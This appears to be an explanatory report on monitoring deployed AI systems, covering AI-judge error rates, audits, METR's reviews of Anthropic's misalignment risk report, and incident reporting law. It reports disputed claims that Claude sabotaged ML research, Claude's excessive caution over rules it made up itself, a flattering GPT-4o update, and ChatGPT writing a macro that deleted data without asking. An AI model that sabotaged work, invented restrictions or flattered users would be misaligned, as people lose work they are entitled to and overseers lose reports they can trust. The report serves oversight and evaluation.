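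Users can be right that something is wrong but have little evidence about why. In a November 2026 dispute, for example, several users accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging machine-learning projects. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who compared a model that Claude had supervised for 24,000 training steps with one that Google's Gemini had trained for 4,000. Such a comparison cannot distinguish sabotage from an ordinary mistake or bad luck.

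Better comparisons weakened the accusation. 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that when Xinya Du corrected an experiment on the question, the gap shrank to 7% and was no longer statistically significant. Some users had also relied on Claude's own admissions as evidence, but Drew Breunig, a software founder quoted in 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), objected that models nearly always apologise when challenged, even if they made the right choice.

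Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution, in which Claude held too firmly to rules it had made up during long tasks. But he acknowledged that for two days after launching Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had restricted some language-model research without telling users. The company apologised on June 10 and made the restrictions visible.

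Fable 5.2 also has a publicly announced limit on abilities that could speed up AI development. A poor result caused by that limit might look to a user like a mistake by the model. To tell the two apart, researchers could give several models the same AI research tasks and similar tasks outside AI, repeat each many times, and have graders score the results without knowing which model produced them.

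### What privacy-preserving summaries leave out

Developers could investigate complaints more easily if they read every conversation, but people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. As a compromise, software can summarise conversations so that analysts see only general patterns. Sharma and colleagues used an Anthropic tool called Clio to study 1.5 million conversations this way. A language model classified the conversations and described the relevant behaviour, then software grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group.

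The lender could use the same method on its chatbot. Staff might learn from a summary that many customers ask about payment holidays and receive confusing answers, without seeing anyone's finances. The summary would be much less useful for finding a bug that appeared only after a particular sequence of messages, because it would not preserve their exact wording and order. If the lender also dropped very small groups to protect individuals, it could lose the only examples of a rare fault.

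The classifications and summaries can be wrong too. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who treated the AI as an authority over them, but their classifier also flagged users who demanded that the AI call them "Master". They also found that some group summaries did not accurately reflect the original conversations. They caution against treating their results as precise rates.

The researchers also examined each conversation separately. If a user took harmful advice on Monday and described the consequences in a new conversation on Friday, they could not connect the two. To study changes over a year, they had to use conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic kept others for only a limited time. Signs of potential harm became more common in the rated conversations, but the researchers could not tell whether the model's behaviour had changed or different people had begun to leave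 ratings. The mix of complaints can also change. As models make fewer simple mistakes, for example, complaints about those mistakes may decline, and other problems would then make up a larger share of the feedback.

Some faults can be traced without reading the conversation. The lender could record the time, model version and server for every answer, and count complaints by each. If one server drew unusually many complaints, engineers could send it invented test questions. For faults that depend on what a customer wrote, the lender could ask anyone who clicks thumbs-down for permission to read that conversation. Staff could then read the exact words, but only from customers who noticed a problem and agreed to share the conversation.

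## How reliable are AI judges that review outputs?

An AI judge can check every conversation, including those that nobody complained about, but it makes mistakes. When faults are rare, even a judge that is right 99% of the time can produce mostly false alarms.

### Building a judge

Suppose the lender wants to know how often its chatbot gives customers false information about fees. It writes a criterion, such as "the answer contradicts our published terms", and adds examples of answers that do and don't meet it. The judge returns a yes or no, or a score. Staff then label a sample of conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the lender compares their labels with those verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it clears.

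Sharma and colleagues built a judge to rate how severely conversations could distort users' beliefs. They defined four levels, from none to severe, with example phrases. A cheap model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems, so Opus never rated the other 10% or so. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a person's. That standard is easy to meet, because a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on those that people rated severe.

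Giving the judge the right answer helps more than giving it a detailed scoring guide. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six judges grade exam answers and measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from the answers rather than the judges. On 12 of the questions, reliability was 0.880 with the full guide and 0.888 with only the official answer, but it fell to 0.628 when the judges had neither. The lender should therefore give its judge the published terms. Judges are likely to be less reliable on the many conversations that have no official answer.

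### Searching for conversations that upset users

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a January 2026 OpenAI study in which AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for worsening user sentiment, then considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain it. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained.

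Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This makes them a good place to look for violations, but most violations may be in other conversations. If sentiment worsened in 5% of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would contain only about 10% of all violations.

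The judges found some faults that users had apparently not noticed, but only in conversations where something had upset the user. The method cannot show how common faults are among satisfied users, such as those who liked the flattering GPT-4o update. A judge can find those faults only by looking for the behaviour itself, as Sharma and colleagues' judge did.

OpenAI also tested the judges on conversations that human experts had scored for severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5 did best, followed by o3 and then o1, both at estimating severity and at finding real problems without false alarms. But the test set deliberately contained more faults than ordinary traffic, so a smaller share of flags would be correct in live use.

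### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 0.1% of the lender's 100,000 chatbot conversations contain a fault, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or 8%, are real. The judge is still useful because staff can find 90 faults by reading 1,089 conversations instead of 100,000. But the lender should not discipline a supplier or withdraw the chatbot based on unchecked flags. For half of the flags to be real, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.91%.

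OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting rare kinds of conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a judge that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other messages would flag 9 real cases and about 1,000 false ones per 100,000 messages.

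### Correcting the fault rate

The share of conversations that a judge flags is a poor estimate of the share with faults. Here it is 1.089%, almost 11 times the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such figures with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If $\theta$ is the true fault rate, the flagged rate $p$ combines the faults caught and the sound answers wrongly flagged:

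$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%, which is correct.

If the supplier updates the judge and its specificity drops from 99% to 98.8%, the judge flags about 1,289 conversations instead of 1,089. If the lender doesn't notice and still uses 99% in the formula, its estimated fault rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.32%. The chatbot appears three times worse, though its answers haven't changed. The same drop would matter much less if faults were common. With a true fault rate of 20%, the estimate would rise only to 20.2%.

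The correction can be too imprecise for rare faults even when the judge hasn't changed. If the lender measured specificity on 1,000 sound conversations, the 95% margin on the corrected rate would be about 0.7 percentage points, seven times the rate itself. Reducing the margin to 0.05 points would take about 190,000 labelled conversations, more than the lender has.

Having staff check the flags is cheaper. If they read all 1,089 and confirm 90, the lender can divide 90 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 and estimate 100 faults, without knowing the specificity. If they read only a random 300, they could estimate the number of real faults among all the flags at about 90, give or take 30. The lender still needs a good estimate of sensitivity, which requires a collection of known faults.

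Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when faults become more common, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but these may change when the chatbot does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well one judge separated right from wrong answers to biology questions, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The result was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. The formula divides by this value, so a low value magnifies any error in the numerator. In one comparison on biology questions, using the same correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The lender should therefore measure its judge again whenever it replaces the chatbot. This also applies if it combines the judge's verdicts with a few human labels, as in prediction-powered inference.

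### Order, length and family

Some judges compare two answers, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that this problem has nearly disappeared in five recent language models. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did. For two judges from 2024, it changed 37 and 21 more.

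*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports worse results. Swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The judges were mostly older models, had to pick a winner, and may have been comparing summaries of similar quality. An operator can handle this by asking for a verdict in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as a tie. The problem doesn't arise when the judge grades one answer at a time, as the lender's does.

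Length is harder to correct for, because judges differ in whether they favor or penalize it. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people considered two answers equally good but a judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. But Lukassen and colleagues found that all five recent language models they tested marked down a good answer when it contained padding. An emotional tone also affected the models' judgments, although the rewriting that added the emotion may have made the answers less clear.

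Judges also tend to favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. To separate bias from answer quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. This bias appeared even when the models weren't told which model had written each answer, and telling them reduced it slightly.

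Judges may favor answers from their own model family because they prefer text they find easy to predict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four older families of open models. They found that a judge gave answers from its own family 3 to 8 percentage points more support than other judges gave them. Each word or word fragment in those answers was also about twice as predictable to the judge as in answers from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

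AI judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used instructions that a program could check, such as "no commas". Some judges were considerably more likely to pass an answer that broke an instruction if they had written it. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced this bias but did not remove it. Lin found no preference for a judge's own family when the judges had a scoring guide, but that study covered only two families and 24 questions, so it could have missed a small preference.

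### Errors that judges share

A second judge could in theory remove most false flags. If it had the same sensitivity and specificity as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real flags and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the confirmed flags would be real. But if it still confirmed 81 real flags and repeated half of the first judge's false ones, only 14% of the confirmed flags would be real.

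Different AI judges are unlikely to make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the errors about which Jev, a cheap model built for classification, was most confident. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated those errors.

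The judge can also share a mistake with the model it is checking. Suppose the lender's chatbot tells customers that a late payment never affects their credit record, and the judge has learned the same false rule. The judge will approve the answer every time, and so will a second judge that has learned the same rule. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that comparing models can't reveal consistent errors of this kind, because the models' answers don't contradict each other. To discover the mistake, the lender needs its published terms or a person who knows them.

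### When people disagree

Human labels are imperfect too. OpenAI found that mental health clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two researchers agreed on 66.5% of the 400 pairs of answers they compared. Some of a judge's apparent error may therefore be disagreement about the standard. Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI judges agreed with one another more than with human labels whenever most criteria used a rating scale, but noted that noisy labels could produce this pattern.

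Labelling mistakes are especially damaging when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a fault, and staff recognise all of them but also wrongly mark 1% of sound answers as faulty. They would label 1,099 conversations as faulty. A perfect judge would flag only the 100 real faults, so the lender would measure its sensitivity as 9% instead of 100%.

Lee and colleagues' method assumes that people have settled such disagreements before anyone calculates the judge's error rates. The lender could have a second person review every answer that the first reviewer labels faulty, and record the reasons for any disagreement. If the reviewers often disagree about whether an incomplete answer "contradicts" the terms, the lender needs to rewrite the criterion before adjusting the judge.

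### Fixed test sets and fresh labels

The lender can tell a change in the judge from a change in the chatbot by keeping a fixed set of old conversations with human labels and having the judge regrade them regularly. Changes to the chatbot can't affect those conversations, so if the scores shift, the judge has changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a continuous monitor that applies a betting test to the gap between an AI judge's scores and human scores. In the main experiment, Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, which raised some average scores by up to 7 points out of 100. When the judge regraded one of 200 fixed items after every five live outputs, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 fixed items and one regraded after every 20 live outputs, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Even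 when nothing had changed, an ordinary test repeated at every step without correction raised false alarms in 75% of runs on the first dataset.

A much smaller drop in specificity, from 99% to 98.8%, would probably not show up in 200 items. On 4,000 sound conversations, it would raise the number of false flags from about 40 to 48. That difference could easily be chance if the lender drew a new sample each time. If it reused the same 4,000 conversations, and eight new flags appeared while none of the old ones disappeared, chance would be unlikely to explain the change. However, judges vary from run to run. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, five recent language models repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on one set of comparisons, so the lender might need to have the judge grade each conversation several times.

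The lender should also run the fixed set before switching to a new version of the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models that scored research proposals. One new version was more lenient, which a lender could correct by adjusting the scores. Another gave 93% of proposals the same score while still writing specific comments on each one, and no adjustment could recover the lost differences. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 gradings to find such problems before the new judge is used.

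A fixed set cannot show how the judge handles new kinds of conversation. If the lender introduced a loan with different fees and forgot to give the judge the new terms, the judge would score the old set as accurately as before but flag correct answers about the new loan as errors. Staff need to label new conversations regularly and correct the labels in the fixed set when the terms change.

Staff should sample cleared conversations as well as flagged ones, but a small random sample will rarely contain a fault the judge missed. Only 10 of the 98,911 cleared conversations in the example are faulty, so staff would have to read nearly 10,000 on average to find one. They can also add conversations that customers complained about to the sample, or insert known errors into sound answers and count how many the judge catches. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the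 judge look more sensitive than it is.

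## What do audits and incident reports add?

The lender chooses its own thresholds and AI judge, and decides which alarms to dismiss, so its monitoring can miss problems that its staff overlook or would rather not find. An audit is an examination by someone else, such as a regulator, a customer or a hired firm. Operators monitor a system to find faults in time to fix them, while auditors check whether the operator's claims about the system and its monitoring are true. Incident reports describe individual cases of harm, including some that neither the operator nor the auditor thought to look for.

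### What an auditor needs

| Evidence | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Logs of inputs, scores and overrides | Whether the lender's published figures match its records |
| Every model version, with dates | Whether an old application still gets the score on file |
| Thresholds and changes to them | Whether someone loosened a limit, when and why |
| Alarm history | Which alarms staff investigated, and how long they took |
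| Test access | How the system and its monitor respond to new cases |

A list of alarms is hard to interpret without the thresholds that triggered them. If the lender had raised its threshold from 260 defaults a month to 300, an auditor who saw only the alarms might mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

Test access matters because the alarm history contains only the faults the monitor caught. The auditor could send a batch of applications with incomes in cents to a copy of the system and see whether the data checks block it.

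Human review also needs testing. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, uses X-rays as an example in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital can require a clinician to look at every image that an AI system has interpreted, but the clinician may only glance at it, and the requirement does not show how often clinicians catch serious errors. An auditor could measure this by planting wrong readings among test images. Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. An auditor can check this by reading the protocol and watching a drill.

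### Continuous auditing

Continuous auditing uses software to repeat parts of an audit every day instead of once a year. The idea comes from accounting, where Vasarhelyi and Halper described a system for large computerised records at AT&T Bell Laboratories in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991). For the lender, the auditor's software could:

1. confirm that every decision has a log entry with the inputs, score and model version;
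2. rerun a random sample of applications through the recorded version and compare the scores;
3. compare the thresholds in use with the approved ones;
4. list alarms that staff have left open past their deadline;
5. recalculate published figures, such as each group's approval rate, from the original records.

If rescoring 300 randomly chosen applications reproduces every logged score, the rule of three puts the share of wrongly recorded scores below about 1%. The log is then probably accurate, but the scores may still be poor predictions.

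Software can also detect changes to old records. For each new record $r_t$, it computes a short code from the record and the previous code:

$$h_t = H(r_t, h_{t-1})$$

The function $H$ gives a different code if even one character changes. If the auditor receives the latest code every night, the lender cannot alter last month's records without producing codes that differ from those the auditor already holds. A record that was false from the start would still pass this check.

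Other parts of an audit need judgement. Software can confirm that the lender followed its 4% limit on blank incomes, but someone has to decide whether 4% was a sensible limit, or whether an income rule justifies a gap in approvals. The problem is greater for risks that nobody knows how to measure well. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies for loss-of-control risk, because they make few standardised claims about it that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, for example, but training may have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks only.

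### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of what an auditor has to judge. One section covers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It combines several claims, including that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that staff would probably prevent certain kinds of harm. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of the models, with automated reviews after the fact and classifiers that block some actions. An auditor could use the logs to check whether the classifiers ran, but not whether strong covert capabilities are unlikely.

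Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from advanced AI. Their best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

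Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge the examples Anthropic chose to include but could not compare them with the underlying logs. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a company can veto reviews, readers cannot know how many were never published, which makes the published ones harder to interpret as a group.

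METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. It could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a related assessment published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR therefore had a better basis for its conclusions, but readers did not have the evidence they needed to check them.

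Outside reviewers sometimes reject a company's argument. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. This does not mean that the risk was high.

### Testing chatbots on election questions

Outsiders can test a public product without the company's cooperation, but what they test may differ slightly from what the public uses. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

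Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Other companies use this interface to build products on Claude, and it can lack instructions and tools that Anthropic adds to its public chatbot. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the public website. That weakens the objection, but how much depends on how many answers the nonprofit compared. With 100 separate questions on each interface and an error rate of one in three, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 13 percentage points. Asking both interfaces the same questions on the same day, several times each, would give a more precise comparison.

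Even the right interface can change during a test. CyberScoop, a news site, describes another election study in which, between the first and second rounds, Google's AI product stopped giving written summaries. In private browsing mode, it began answering election questions with only links. Auditors therefore need to record the date, interface and settings for every answer, as well as the model's name.

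Election questions suit this kind of audit because official sources give the right answers, but those answers vary by place. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that deadlines and procedures differ across the 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, so someone given the answer for the wrong state can miss a deadline. An overall error rate depends on which places and questions the testers choose. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examined accuracy, sources and differences between languages. None of these rates measures how many voters received a wrong answer, which would require knowing what voters asked.

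### Why incident counts are not rates

An incident report describes a particular event in which an AI system caused or may have caused harm. It can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had tested for, and one well-investigated case may be enough to justify a fix. The number of reports is much harder to interpret. If people use a system $N$ times, a share $h$ of uses cause harm and people report a share $r$ of those harms, the expected number of reports is

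$$C = N \times h \times r$$

Suppose hospitals use one device a million times a year. It harms a patient in 200 of those uses (0.02%), and hospitals report 5% of the harms, or 10. They use another device 10,000 times a year. It harms a patient in 10 of those uses (0.1%), and hospitals report half of the harms, or 5. The second device has half as many reports as the first but is five times as likely to cause harm on each use.

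In practice, the number of uses and the share of harms reported are usually unknown. HIT Consultant, a health-technology news site, points out that US healthcare has no central, standardised way to track how often AI errors reach patients. To gather more cases, ECRI has expanded its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI. It asks clinicians to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error, investigates the reports and tells the senders what it found. If this works, reports will increase even if the tools do not get worse.

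News coverage also affects which incidents are recorded. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws heavily on press reports, and journalists favour cases that are unusual, severe or connected to a famous company. A chatbot that insults a customer may make the news, but a credit model that wrongly refuses 200 applicants probably won't, because each applicant sees only an ordinary refusal.

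Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have similar gaps. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports, and the researchers concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging safety and effectiveness. A device with no reports may be safe, rarely used or faulty in ways that nobody has noticed.

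The FDA's reporting tool leaves out some problems. The American Hospital Association told the agency that the tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and suggested adding variables for an algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it serves. If an algorithm that used to find 90% of tumours now finds 85%, it misses five more in every 100, but each extra miss looks like the earlier ones, so no single clinician has an incident to report.

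### The FDA's contract with ECRI

ECRI (2026) announced on December 3 that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI medical devices perform in real use. Schabacker had mentioned the contract two weeks earlier, without giving its value or naming any hospitals, and said the aim was to measure performance over time. The monitoring could provide the number of uses and the comparison between hospitals that individual reports lack.

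*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of US hospitals will take part, ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, and the results will appear in public dashboards and independent evaluations. Recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months begin only after that, the full data will not be available until spring 2028.

Late labels and the effects of treatment on outcomes will complicate this project too. Hospitals that volunteer may also have more staff and better records than those that don't, so their devices could perform better than average. The contract covers measurement, and the FDA would have to decide separately what to do about a device that performed badly.

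### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets the broadest duties among the laws discussed here. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident, and within these limits after someone responsible becomes aware of it:

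| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

These articles cover only high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 55 already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

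The EU AI Act requires operators to keep a high-risk system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months, but the lender's labels take 12 months to arrive. If the lender kept logs for only six months, it would delete the record of each decision before learning whether the decision was right. The Act's reporting deadlines run from when someone becomes aware of an incident. Unlawful discrimination can count as a serious incident, but a lender that never compares groups may never become aware of it.

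In the United States, reporting duties depend on the agency and how the AI is used. Under the FDA's device-reporting rules, manufacturers have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act urgently to prevent serious harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. Much of the AI that hospitals use falls outside these rules because, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, the FDA regulates only a subset of healthcare applications as medical devices.

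The FDA is still considering what monitoring to expect for AI-enabled medical devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes the agency's request for advice on detecting drift after deployment. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them (FDA, 2026).

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems before using them and monitor them afterwards. A system is high-impact if it serves as a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must stop using a system that doesn't meet the memorandum's minimum practices unless they grant it a waiver. The memorandum does not apply to private lenders.

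### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how an audit requirement can fail. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have needed an independent bias audit no more than a year old. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. But the law sets no limit on the gap between groups, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

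For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

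A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and that the city received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if they do not know an employer used it, so the low number of complaints was poor evidence of compliance.

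### Should monitoring be shared and public?

The best argument for shared monitoring is that one organisation may see too few cases to notice a rare error. If a device makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 scans, a hospital that performs 5,000 scans a year will see one every two years on average. A hundred such hospitals would together see about 50 a year. Comparing hospitals also helps locate the cause. An error that occurs everywhere probably comes from the device, while one that occurs at a single site may come from its scanner or staff.

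The main objection is the staff time required. If 100 hospitals each had clinicians check 200 cases a quarter, at ten minutes per case, this would take more than 13,000 hours a year, or about seven full-time clinicians. That might be reasonable for one widely used device, but not for each of the more than 1,600 the FDA has authorised. 24x7, a magazine about medical equipment, reports the AHA's concern about limits on adoption in rural and safety-net hospitals, which have the least capacity for extra work. But leaving those hospitals out would mean learning little about how well the devices work for their patients.

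Regulators could reduce the cost by monitoring fewer devices. The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a US policy group, proposes special surveillance only for devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the Health Innovation Alliance, which wants compulsory studies for high-risk devices and lighter oversight for others. Focusing on risk makes sense, but regulators would have to identify the risky devices in advance. A cheap random check of the rest would help find any they missed.

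Privacy and trade secrecy call for different protections. Hospitals could share totals instead of patient records, though totals for very small groups can still identify someone, and analysts cannot divide totals into new groups later. For devices that need periodic retesting, the Paragon Health Institute describes a design in which hospitals never see the manufacturer's code and the manufacturer never sees patient data. The design would also keep the manufacturer's criteria for passing confidential. This goes too far for a public system, because a hospital learns little from a passing result if it does not know how many errors the manufacturer allowed.

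Keeping code secret is easier to justify than keeping results secret. A public monitor could publish each device's error rate, margin of uncertainty and number of cases without revealing how the device works. When a company withholds evidence, a reasonable minimum is to let the reviewer disclose that something is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it, as the terms of METR's November review do.
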